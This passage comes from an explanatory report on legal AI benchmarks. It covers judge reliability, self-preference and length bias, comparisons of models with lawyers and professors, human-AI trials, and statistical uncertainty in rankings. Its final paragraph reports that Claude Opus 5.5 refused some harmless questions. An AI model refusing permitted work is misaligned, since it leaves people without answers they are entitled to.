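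Chen and colleagues took the fairer approach for their benchmark of Chinese law, comparing the judge with each of three experts separately. Their judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with an expert on 79.36% of criteria on average, with a kappa of 0.589. This average is comparable to the 79% to 87% range rather than to GPT-5.4's 87.4%, so Qwen3.6-27B may not be the worse judge.

### From one criterion to a whole answer

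Under all-pass scoring, a single wrong verdict can fail a perfect answer, so a benchmark can end up measuring mostly the judge's mistakes. Suppose an answer meets all nine of its criteria, and GPT-5.4 has an independent 10.4% chance of wrongly failing each one. The answer would then pass 37% of the time (0.896⁹). With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, it would pass 25% of the time.

Wrongly passing a criterion distorts all-pass scores less than wrongly failing one. If errors were independent, an answer that misses one criterion out of nine would get an all-pass score only about 7% of the time, because GPT-5.4 would have to pass that criterion by mistake and grade the other eight correctly. These few false passes would not offset the false fails, so all-pass scores would be far too low.

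The scores show that the errors can't be independent. If they were, a model with flawless answers would get 37%, but Claude Opus 4.8 got 42.9%, and its answers were almost certainly not flawless. Accounting for differences in rubric length raises the ceiling only to about 40%.

The calibration study also suggests that GPT-5.4's errors on individual criteria are not independent. When Drozdov and colleagues combined the marks into a verdict on each answer, GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority on 39 of the 45 answers (86.7%), with a kappa of 0.710. The agreement rate and kappa together imply that the attorneys passed either about 16 answers or about 29. The answers had an average of 7.6 marked criteria each. If its errors were independent, GPT-5.4 would have wrongly failed at least nine of the answers that the attorneys passed, but it disagreed with them on only six answers in total,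 counting errors in both directions.

The errors must therefore cluster in certain answers, as we'd expect if the criteria depend on one another. In the trailer question, a judge that misreads what an answer says about the haulier accepting the trailers may also wrongly fail the answer on the irrevocable promises criterion. Two errors in the same answer affect an all-pass score no more than one does.

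Six disagreements in 45 answers still leave a lot of uncertainty about any individual answer. Even if we treat the answers as independent, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 74% to 94%, and the real range is wider because the answers came from only 15 questions. Attorneys agreed with one another on 87.9% of whole answers, which is again a pairwise figure and corresponds to about 94% agreement with the majority.

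Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, with about 60 criteria per task, leaves even less room for error. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of the criteria that perfect work met, and the errors were independent, the work would pass 30% of the time. At GPT-5.4's rate of 10.4%, it would pass about once in 700 attempts. The leading models complete about a quarter of the tasks, so Harvey's judges must either make far fewer such errors or concentrate them in a few tasks. Harvey's criteria are often very specific, which probably helps.

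These errors affect rankings less than scores, because a strict judge tends to be strict with every system. In *BenGER*, five alternative judges put twelve systems in nearly the same order as the main judge, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. When Chen and colleagues replaced their judge with three others, at least 98.7% of the pairs among 18 models stayed in the same order. But that figure is raised by four models that scored below 20%, which any reasonable judge would put last. The main judge's agreement with human experts on the order of six stronger models was lower, at 90%. Judges can share a mistaken preference, so their agreement with one another is weaker evidence than their agreement with lawyers.

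### Length and style

Both lawyers and models tend to prefer longer answers. This preference is partly reasonable, since a careful legal answer must cover exceptions that a careless one leaves out. *JudgmentBench* tried to measure how much of the preference comes from length itself.

The researchers used different instructions to have Claude Opus 4.6 write work products at three levels of quality for 30 tasks. Lawyers comparing two products preferred the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. Because higher-quality products also tended to be longer, the researchers regenerated the lower-quality ones to reverse which product was longer, and had returning lawyers make 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for higher quality was associated with length.

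A model trained or selected on such preferences could gain a good deal by writing more. The preferences don't prove that the lawyers were biased, because some of the quality may have come from the extra material.

Rubrics are supposed to prevent this by directing attention to specific content. But in the same study, lawyers who scored the products with Harvey's rubrics gave the higher-level product a better score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. They took a median of 4.7 minutes per evaluation, compared with 1.9 minutes for a direct comparison. On individual criteria, about three-quarters of the comparisons between quality levels were ties. The rubrics may not have captured real differences in quality, or the instructions may have changed things that were rightly left out of the rubrics, such as how readily the answer took a position.

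Model judges had the same difficulty and didn't match the lawyers closely. The average rank correlation between GPT-5.4's ordering of the quality levels and the lawyers' was 0.375 for direct comparisons and 0.200 for rubrics. These correlations are noisy because each task had only three levels. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did better on both (0.611 and 0.242), so a stronger model isn't necessarily a better judge.

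A detailed rubric can stop a model judge from rewarding padding. *BenGER*'s judge gave some answers of more than 2,000 words half marks or less for applying the law to the facts and for depth. It also gave answers that copied the reference answer's wording slightly less credit than the blind reviewers did. It agreed with the reviewers least on presentation and form, where the standards are harder to write down.

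Whether a person or a language model wrote an answer may matter more than the answer's style. The correlation between *BenGER*'s judge and the reviewers' average was 0.76 on answers written by people and 0.64 on answers written by language models. *BenGER* also tested whether each judge could replace a randomly chosen reviewer. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 met that standard on human answers, though the result is tentative because there were only five reviewers. All six judges did worse on model answers, and GPT-5.4-mini didn't match any of the reviewers. A benchmark builder should therefore validate a judge on answers from the kind of system it will grade, as Vals AI did. By November 2026, though, the models on Vals AI's leaderboard were newer than any in its calibration study, so the judge's error rate on their answers could differ.

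### Do judges favour their own family?

Two studies from 2026 found that language models can score higher when a model from the same developer grades them, although neither study tested legal research.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank answers to medical questions, and found that they ranked their own answers higher than outside judges did. They overranked answers from their own model family by about the same amount, but that calculation included their own answers, so it doesn't show a separate preference for related models. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. Removing the rubric didn't weaken it, and seven of the eight judges still favoured themselves. The study concludes that judges prefer the kind of answer they would write, whether or not they know who wrote it.

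*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested twelve models as judges on tasks that included medical conversations and coding. Self-preference grew with the length of the answer, perhaps because longer answers are harder to evaluate. It was also stronger when a judge correctly identified an answer as its own. This is compatible with the finding about hidden names, because a model might recognise its own style without seeing a name. Legal research answers often run to 1,000 words or more, so self-preference would be relatively strong for them if the pattern carries over to law.

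Drozdov and colleagues report no leniency of this kind. Their evidence is that each candidate judge agreed least with the attorneys when grading models from its own provider. But leniency could also cause low agreement, since a judge that gave those models undeserved passes would disagree with the attorneys more often. To tell, we'd need to know whether the disagreements were mostly undeserved passes or undeserved failures.

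The benchmark's results are more reassuring, because GPT-5.4 ranked a Claude model first and the closely related GPT-5.4-mini last. This rules out a very large bias toward related models, but not one of a few percentage points, which could decide the order of models with similar scores. GPT-5.5, for example, finished 1.5 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

One remedy is to use judges from several developers. Grupen and colleagues grade Harvey's benchmark with judges from different model families and average the results. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations, goes further by excluding any judge from the same company as the model under test. It takes the median score when three judges remain and the mean when two do.

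A drawback of excluding judges is that different models then face different panels. Suppose that three judges would typically give the same work 70, 60 and 40. Most models would get the median, 60. A model from the same company as the most generous judge would lose the 70 and get 50, the mean of the other two, so the rule meant to prevent favouritism would lower its score by ten points. Even with complete panels, switching from the median to the mean would change the two main scores in *DLawBench* by about four points on average.

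### What happens when the judge changes

Two organisations run Harvey's 120 private tasks with different judges. Vals AI uses Harvey's pair, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and averages their pass rates. Artificial Analysis averages the verdicts of GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, among which it found "minimal self-preference". It also gives zero to work that contains a material hallucination. These are their November 2026 results for nine models that appear in both tables, using the highest effort setting that Artificial Analysis lists:

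| Model | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.25% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.08% | 11.1% | 0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.08% | 8.6% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.25% | 6.9% | 0.09 |
| Wonder | 23.75% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Wonder Full | 23.33% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.25% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.33% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
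| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.00% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

GPT-6.2 Astra is far behind Meta's two Wonder models in one column and ahead of both in the other. The extra hallucination check, rather than the judges, probably explains most of the change in ranking. As the last column shows, the first four models rarely hallucinate, so the check hardly affects them, and their scores differ by less than two percentage points between the two tests. Four of the five models that hallucinate more often lost between 9 and 14 points.

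The two organisations use different harnesses as well as different judges, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the judges. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher with Artificial Analysis even though the hallucination check can only lower a score, so the harness or the judges must have raised its score. Self-preference doesn't explain the general pattern, since Grok 4.7's score halved on the panel that included Grok 4.7. To measure the effect of the judges alone, both panels would have to grade the same finished work.

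Averaging two judges' scores also hides how often they disagree about the same work. Gemini 4 Argon's leading score of 27.08% means that the two judges gave it 65 passes out of 240. They might have both passed the same 32 tasks and disagreed on only one, or they might never have passed the same task. Publishing the share of tasks that both judges passed would show how often they agreed.

Grading can also change when a benchmark replaces its judge with a newer model. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis graded Harvey's tasks with Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, and it now warns readers not to compare those scores with the current ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) supports that caution, finding that a newer judge may be stricter or more lenient than the one it replaces and may also rank answers differently. A correction can make the old scores comparable if the new judge is harsher by a constant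 amount, but if the ranking has changed, someone has to grade the old answers again. The study recommends having both judges grade a fixed set of answers before the switch to find out which is the case.

### Grading law that the judge could not have found

GPT-5.4 may seem a strange choice of grader because it would probably do badly on the same questions if it had to answer them from memory. GPT-5.5, a later model from the same developer, fully answered only 6.8% of them without search tools.

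The rubric makes this possible because it states the law. If a criterion requires an answer to state that § 8.2A-407 makes the haulier's promises irrevocable on acceptance, the judge only has to read the answer and check for that statement. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers graded answers to questions about statutes with the official answer and the relevant legal documents in front of them. Their kappa was 0.88, higher than the attorneys' 0.644 in Vals AI's calibration study. The task didn't need specialised legal training, and the questions may also have been simpler.

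A model judge in the same study was stricter than the human graders. It rejected 15% of the answers they accepted and accepted only 3% of those they rejected. It tended to fail answers that were correct but less specific than the official one. This strictness is a fairly safe fault in a legal test, though it would lower the score of a model that wrote short answers.

According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges without a reference answer tend to give too much credit to wrong answers. This makes sense for law, where a wrong answer can cite real cases and sound professional. According to the same paper, judges with only a reference answer mark down correct answers that the reference omits.

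If an answer to the trailer question relies on the lease's payment clause instead of the statute, the judge has to decide whether that reasoning is sound without help from the reference answer. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, instructs its judges to credit departures from the reference solution only if they are legally sound. The instruction is right, but judges need legal knowledge to follow it, which the reference was supposed to make unnecessary. *BenGER* found that its judge and human reviewers disagreed especially often about results reached by a different route from the reference solution.

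The lawyers and law librarians who graded Vals AI's October 2025 study could use their professional judgment when a reference answer fell short. Vals AI could give a model judge search tools to fill gaps in its knowledge, but would then have to establish that the judge's research was reliable, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure in the models it tests.

Adding more judges helps when they make different mistakes. *GPBam* cites a study of German exam answers in which the pooled marks of three models were closer to the experts' marks than those of the best single model. But if all the judges compare an answer with the same incomplete reference, they may all reject it for the same bad reason, and their agreement will make the verdict look more certain than it is.

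Lawyers would spend less time grading if they checked only the answers that depart from the reference. Grading the thirteen original models on Legal Research Bench took about 50,000 verdicts. If the judge flagged 2% of them as possible alternative routes, and an attorney spent ten minutes on each, the review would take about 170 hours, roughly a tenth of the time that attorneys spent building the benchmark. This would work only if the judge detected that an answer took a different route, instead of marking the criterion as unmet.

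## Comparing models with human professionals

A legal benchmark score doesn't show how a model compares with lawyers unless lawyers have taken the same test. In the few studies that make this comparison, AI mostly does better, but the results depend heavily on how much time, information and feedback the lawyers had.

### What a human baseline needs

A human baseline is the score that people get on a test under stated conditions. Those people should be qualified for the task. On the trailer question, a Virginia lawyer who drafts equipment leases might go straight to Article 2A, while an equally able divorce lawyer would have to start from scratch. Participants also need the same question as the model, comparable research tools, and enough time and motivation to work carefully.

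Changing these conditions can greatly change the human baseline. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies the judgments that courts grant when a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Research attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles have about four minutes per debt collection case to check more than a dozen requirements. In a sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none, although six had defects that should have ruled out a judgment. Law students new to the task, who had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, rejected 8 of 11 cases with such defects. A model that rejected half of the defective cases would do better than the court but worse than the students.

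Graders should not know who wrote each answer. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), lawyers and law students rated documents labelled as human-written as more correct than those labelled as AI-generated. They generally preferred a longer document to a shorter one, but rated the longer one lower if it had the AI label and the shorter one had the human label.

### The Vals AI result

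The October 2025 study by Vals AI compared four AI products with lawyers on 200 research questions. One U.S. law firm supplied the lawyers, who had experience doing research for clients. They received the same questions and instructions as the products, had two weeks to submit their answers, and could use any research tool that didn't rely on generative AI.

The lawyers scored 69% on average, and the AI products scored between 74% and 78%. The products also did better than the lawyers on accuracy, sources and form, the three parts of the score. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialist legal products (80%, compared with 78% to 81%), but its sources scored six points lower on average.

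The products' average score was higher than the lawyers' on 150 questions, about 75% of the total. The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, which Vals AI attributes to their understanding of context, handling of complex questions across jurisdictions, and judgment in combining sources. The lawyers also had fewer scores of zero.

On the California question about a "sponsor" that sells through an unlicensed broker, the lawyers understood that it concerned a sale of securities and scored 100%. The products scored between 3% and 80%, and some treated it as a real estate question. On whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits and trade associations, the products scored 80% to 100% and the lawyers scored 18%. The lawyers hadn't analysed the exceptions to the general rule, and they cited a case that wasn't authoritative.

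Vals AI also reports that the AI products led by an average of 31 points on the questions where they beat the lawyers, and trailed by an average of 9 points on the questions where the lawyers did better. These margins don't fit the overall scores. A 31-point lead on 150 questions would put the products about 21 points ahead overall, even if the lawyers led by 9 points on all the others. The products' actual lead was 5 to 9 points. Vals AI may have calculated the margins differently, for example by using the best product on each question, so the overall averages are a safer guide.

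### Does AI beat lawyers at legal research?

The scoring rules could explain much of the gap. An answer that reached the right conclusion but left out something in the reference answer got two of the three points for accuracy. If its sources were relevant but weaker than those in the reference answer, it also got two of three points for sources. With full marks for form, its total would be

50 × 2/3 + 40 × 2/3 + 10 = 70%

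The lawyers could therefore have averaged about 69% by giving short, correct answers with slightly weaker sources every time. A mixture of excellent and poor answers could produce the same average, but Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost points for brevity. Some of these deductions were fair. For example, a trade association asking about the Federal Trade Commission needs to know the exceptions, because one may apply to it.

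The baseline also comes from a single firm, and Vals AI doesn't say how many lawyers took part. Few lawyers know all the subjects in the test well. A large firm would normally send each question to a specialist, so the baseline may be too low for such a firm but about right for a general practitioner.

Artificial Lawyer points out that the lawyers apparently had little incentive to keep working on each question and no supervising partner to send back weak answers. They also couldn't ask follow-up questions, whereas an associate could normally ask a partner what "sponsor" meant. This rule hurt the AI products too, because a user can normally correct a chatbot that has misunderstood the question. We don't know which side it hurt more.

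Vals AI put each question to the products at least three times to reduce variation. This would have given the products an advantage if Vals AI then graded the best response.

The four products' lead is real, but the largest legal research vendors were absent from the study, which limits what we can conclude about legal AI in general. The products date from July 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then, so a repeat of the study would probably show a larger lead. But Tara Waters, a consultant who worked on the study, told Artificial Lawyer that the study included no questions about preparing research for court filings, where public chatbots have caused the biggest problems.

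In the study, four products matched the expected answers somewhat better than lawyers from one firm who worked without generative AI or feedback. That result is impressive, but it is too narrow to support the headline that AI beats lawyers.

A similar study of contract drafting had an even closer result. According to LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), lawyers produced reliable first drafts 56.7% of the time, the best lawyer did so 70% of the time, and the best AI tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 73.3% of the time. There were only 30 tasks, so Gemini succeeded on 22, and the best lawyer succeeded on 21 if they also attempted all 30.

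### Law professors and short answers

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders et al., 2026) used questions that first-year students might ask about contract law. Sixteen professors from 14 U.S. law schools, all teaching from the same casebook, submitted questions, and the researchers chose 40. Some were about a case or a rule, while others were about how the law would apply to new facts or why a rule exists. Each professor answered ten questions written by other professors in the group.

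Two Google systems answered all 40 questions: Gemini 2.5 Pro, without any course materials, and NotebookLM, which could consult the casebook. The researchers told both to keep their answers close to the length of the professors' sample answers, which averaged about 90 words. The professors then compared pairs of anonymous answers and chose the one they would rather give to a student, with no option to declare a tie.

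Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* reports that AI answers won 75.33% of their comparisons with professors' answers. It also cites nearly 3,000 comparisons, but that total (2,918) includes some between the two AI systems. All sixteen professors preferred the AI answers overall, though one did so only 56% of the time. The professors' own answers won between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with AI, depending on the professor.

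The professors worked under conditions meant to resemble office hours, which made their task very different from legal research. They were asked to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer, to avoid looking anything up, and to imagine that they had a long line of students and a faculty meeting to get to. Gemini also answered without reference materials, but a professor with an hour and a law library might have written a much better answer.

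The result also reflects preference, which can differ from correctness. The professors considered doctrinal accuracy, clarity and usefulness for teaching, then made one overall choice. They could prefer a clear explanation with a small error to a correct answer that a student would struggle to follow, and they had to choose one answer even if both were wrong. In trial runs, each choice took about 45 seconds, which is enough time for an expert to notice a familiar mistake but not to research an unfamiliar point. Some policy questions have no single correct answer, though, so preference may be the best available measure for them.

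The professors could separately flag answers that would harm student learning, for example by misleading the student. On average, they flagged 3.53% of the AI systems' answers and 12.06% of the professors' answers. Rates for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%, so some professors' answers were flagged less often than either AI system's. These rates are good evidence that the AI answers didn't win just by sounding convincing. But they aren't error rates, since an answer could be flagged for being confusing but not wrong, and a judge could overlook a mistake.

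Length had some influence despite the limit. Salinas and colleagues found that, among seven features of the text, length was the strongest predictor of which answer won. Being one standard deviation longer was associated with nearly twice the odds of winning. However, the AI answers won more often than all seven features together predicted, so their content probably helped too.

The study's claim that the professors' agreement reveals a shared professional standard is less convincing. Professors who judged the same pair agreed about 65% to 77% of the time on average, depending on the type of question. But two judges who each picked the AI answer 75% of the time would agree on 62.5% of pairs (0.75² + 0.25²) even if they had no shared view of which AI answers were better. Agreement was well above this level on policy questions (77%), but only slightly above it on hypothetical cases and questions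 of doctrine.

Salinas and colleagues later used another model, Llama 4 Maverick, to judge answers from newer systems. It ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and every AI system tested above the professors' average. The newer systems may well be even better, but this part of the study relies on a model's preferences instead of the professors'.

### AI and professionals outside law

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) compares models with professionals in 44 occupations, including law. Experienced professionals created tasks based on their own work and supplied finished products, such as a legal brief or an engineering plan. Other experts in the same occupation compared these with a model's work without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the original results. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. By December 2025, OpenAI had reported 70.9%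 for GPT-5.2. These percentages count ties, so they aren't directly comparable with the 75% in the Stanford study, which didn't allow ties.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) uses real freelance projects that clients had paid for and reports how often an agent's finished work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent reached 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

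Both tests use work that professionals produced in their jobs, or work based closely on those jobs, which partly avoids the problem of unmotivated volunteers. But the freelance projects involve a lot of design, video and similar work, so they are a poor guide to legal research. Fable 5.2 did far better than those two models on the *Remote Labor Index* but did poorly on Harvey's legal tasks.

### Lawyers who work with a model

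The comparisons so far are between a person working alone and a model working alone. A lawyer who uses a model can correct its mistakes, but may also accept wrong advice or reject good advice. Together they could therefore do better or worse than either would alone. Researchers can measure the effect of AI help by randomly deciding who gets it.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first such trial of legal analysis, in which some law students had access to GPT-4. These students worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

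*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) reported better results with newer tools. The study recruited 127 students from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. Each did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources. The six tasks included writing to a client, preparing a legal memo and analysing a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit).

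According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), o1-preview and Vincent AI both improved the quality of students' work on four of six tasks. The gains were about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. On five tasks, students finished 12% to 28% faster with o1-preview and 14% to 37% faster with Vincent AI. Neither tool improved the quality of a non-disclosure agreement, the only transactional document in the study.

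The published abstract reports productivity gains of 50% to 130%, while the 2025 version reported gains of up to 140%. If productivity means quality per minute, these figures are surprisingly high. Work that is 28% better and takes 28% less time is a gain of only 78% (1.28 / 0.72 ≈ 1.78). The separate figures for quality and time are easier to interpret.

Most of the improvement in quality came from clearer, better organised and more professional writing, although o1-preview also improved the legal analysis in three tasks. The researchers found 11 hallucinations in work done with o1-preview and 3 in work done with Vincent AI, which was about the same number as in work done without AI. If every student finished every task, there were 254 pieces of work for each tool, so hallucinations were rare with both. The difference between the tools is small enough that chance might explain it.

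A newer trial tested whether using AI leaves students with a weaker understanding of the law. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes how Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues divided about 100 students into two groups. Students first wrote a memo combining five legal sources into a single account of the rule, and those who used Gemini 2.5 Pro did 50% to 70% better and finished faster. On a later task, when neither group could use AI, the students who had used it earlier still did better.

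The AI group's advantage on the later task is encouraging, but it doesn't show that AI improved the students' reasoning. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* explains that students could consult their earlier memos during that task. Those who had used AI had better memos to work from, which could account for their advantage. The AI group's understanding was no worse on a closed-book test, but that test had only six multiple-choice questions.

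At the end, both groups had 20 minutes to revise their work with Gemini. Weak drafts often improved, while strong ones sometimes got worse. Some of this pattern could appear even if the revisions made no difference, because drafts with unusually high marks tend to get lower marks when regraded. But revising with Gemini could plausibly make strong drafts worse, since a rushed writer may accept changes without checking them.

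Other evidence on skill loss is less reassuring. In Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026), Julian Nyarko, who led the Stanford study of professors, cites a Cornell University experiment in which students who used AI on one task did worse on later tasks and gave up sooner.

Worledge and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of people, AI and the two together. Their July 2026 study involved 66 law students reviewing the Los Angeles debt cases. Some had help from an assistant built on GPT-4.1, which recommended whether each legal requirement was satisfied and quoted the relevant lines from the court files. Here is how often each was right:

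| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date proved and claim made in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debt balance proved | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address proved | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Ownership of the debt proved | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Debtor's agreement shown | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request consistent with the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

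On average, students were right about 88% of the time without AI and 94% with it, so the assistant cut their errors nearly in half. They also spent 26% less time on each requirement when they used it. The AI alone was right about 93% of the time, so the students added only about one percentage point to its accuracy. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right.

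The gains were smaller for the most serious errors. Of the 11 cases that the court should have rejected outright, students with AI caught 9, one more than students without it. The gap was larger for requests for too much money, where students with AI caught 17 of 18 and those without it caught 11.

The effect of AI help also depends on its form. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their reading time by 30% without a measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting and quotations both direct the reader to the original text, which makes a recommendation easier to check.

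These trials tested students rather than practising lawyers, who might benefit less from AI or be better at noticing its mistakes. The debt cases were also much easier to check than open-ended legal research, because all the evidence was in about 55 pages of court files.

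## What a benchmark score says about reliability

Benchmark scores can seem more precise than they are. On the November 5, 2026 leaderboard for Legal Research Bench, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 55.77%, while Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for second with 55.29%. They were one question apart, with Gemini 4 Carbon giving 116 fully correct answers out of 208 and the other three giving 115 each.

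### How much of a ranking is chance

Another 208 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. For a score p on n questions, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.5577 × 0.4423 / 208) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so Gemini 4 Carbon's true rate on such questions could be anywhere from about 49% to 63%.

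Comparing two models by their separate intervals wastes information, because both models answered the same questions and tend to fail the same hard ones. A paired comparison looks only at the questions that one model passed and the other failed. If the models are equally good, each of these is like a coin toss. On the full set of 413 questions, Drozdov and colleagues found 52 that only Claude Opus 4.8 passed and 39 that only GPT-5.5 passed. Their test, called McNemar's test, divides the difference by the square root of the total:

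(52 − 39) / √(52 + 39) ≈ 1.36

The test statistic would have to reach 1.96 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Two equally good models would show a difference at least as large as the one observed about 17% of the time.

Only two of the twelve neighbouring pairs in the original ranking passed this test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was clearly ahead of GLM-5.2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly ahead of Kimi K2.6. Even two may be too many, because if every pair were equally matched and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in twelve tests. Holm's correction, which allows for this by setting a stricter threshold, would leave only the first pair. Drozdov and colleagues conclude that the results support tiers of models rather than a strict order.

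How large a lead must be to mean something on the November leaderboard depends on how often the two models disagree. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 disagreed on 22% of questions. If Gemini 4 Carbon and a rival disagreed equally often, they would differ on about 46 of the 208 questions, and Gemini 4 Carbon would need a lead of 14 questions to pass the test. The highest-placed model that far behind is GLM 5.3, in tenth place with 102. If the two models' results were unrelated, the lead would have to be about 20 questions. A lead of one question is not evidence that the leader is better, since two equally good models that disagreed on 46 questions would typically finish about five apart.

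With accuracy this close, other differences matter more. Muse Spark 1.3 Max took about five minutes and cost $0.59 per question, while Fable 5.1 took 57 minutes and cost $23.06. But the cheaper model may be less reliable than its score suggests, because Legal Research Bench doesn't penalise most false statements outside its rubric, and the related Muse Spark 1.3 made many of these on Harvey's tasks.

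### What the average hides

Scores for particular areas of law vary far more than the overall scores do:

| Model | Overall (208 questions) | Health (30) | Administrative (66) | Family (22) | Immigration (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 56% | 70% | 65% | 45% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 80% | 65% | 23% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 80% | 61% | 14% | 45% |
| GLM Legal | 42% | 60% | 47% | 41% | 36% |

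GPT-5.6 Sol fully answered 24 of 30 health questions but only 3 of 22 family questions, so its overall score of 48% is a poor estimate of its performance in either area. GLM Legal ranks 28th overall and costs about five cents per question, but it got 9 of the family questions right, three times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol.

The smallest categories have too few questions to rank models. In immigration law, the leaderboard puts Muse Spark 1.2 first, although it is 24th overall. It answered 6 of 11 questions correctly, one more than Gemini 4 Carbon, and the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from about 28% to 79%.

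Averaging over many models doesn't solve this problem. The 91 models on the leaderboard gave about 2,000 answers, but all to the same 22 family questions. If models' results are as closely correlated as in the original study, those answers carry about as much information as 54 independent ones. Still, family law seems harder for models. The original thirteen models averaged 14.9% on the full set's 45 family questions, compared with 44.2% on 58 health questions.

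Every model that Drozdov and colleagues compared did worse on questions that require reconciling several authorities, but the size of the drop is uncertain. After adjusting for rubric length, number of sources and area of law, they estimate that this requirement multiplies the odds of a fully correct answer by 0.68. That would lower a 29.9% chance of success to about 22%, with a confidence interval of 17% to 29%.

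Models may do worse on questions that span several legal regimes or jurisdictions than on questions about conflicting precedents. They fully answered 21.4% of questions where several legal regimes interact and 21.5% of those comparing jurisdictions, compared with 25.6% of those about resolving conflicting precedents and an average of 27.2% overall. This is weak evidence at most, because only 25 questions were about conflicting precedents. If the pattern holds up, lawyers should be especially careful with answers that combine many rules, even when the rules are consistent.

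An average score can also hide the failure that matters most to a particular user. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) describes a test by Vals AI and the investment group NextLadder Ventures of legal help for the public. The 23 models met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law but only 30% to 50% of those for naming a specific local service, such as a legal-aid office. Most gave users a national directory instead.

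Vals AI required a model to meet 80% of criteria to count as a dependable first contact, and no model did. But if referrals made up a tenth of the criteria, a model could pass with 81% by meeting only 30% of the referral criteria and 87% of the others. Someone facing eviction next week might then get a good explanation of the law but no one to contact for help. A separate minimum score for referrals would prevent this.

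### Right once and right every time

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a model that answers correctly today may fail tomorrow. Legal Research Bench ran each question once per model. Its standard error includes both variation between runs and variation from the choice of questions, because either can change the pass-or-fail results. Drozdov and colleagues say that their uncertainty figures leave out variation between runs because they ran each question only once, but a single run only prevents them from telling how much of the uncertainty comes from each source.

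To separate them, researchers repeat the questions and report two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all k are. If a model gets a question right in c of n runs, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose the model is right in five of six runs. Its single-run accuracy is 83%. Any four of the six runs must include a correct one, so pass@4 is 100%. But only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs are all correct, so pass^4 is 33%.

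*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, applies these measures to tasks that most people find easy. The researchers wrote 136 groups of four similar questions, 544 in all, and ran each question six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single run. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to get all four questions in a group right on four runs each.

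Small differences in accuracy on single runs became much larger on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single runs but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure, partly because it refused some harmless questions.

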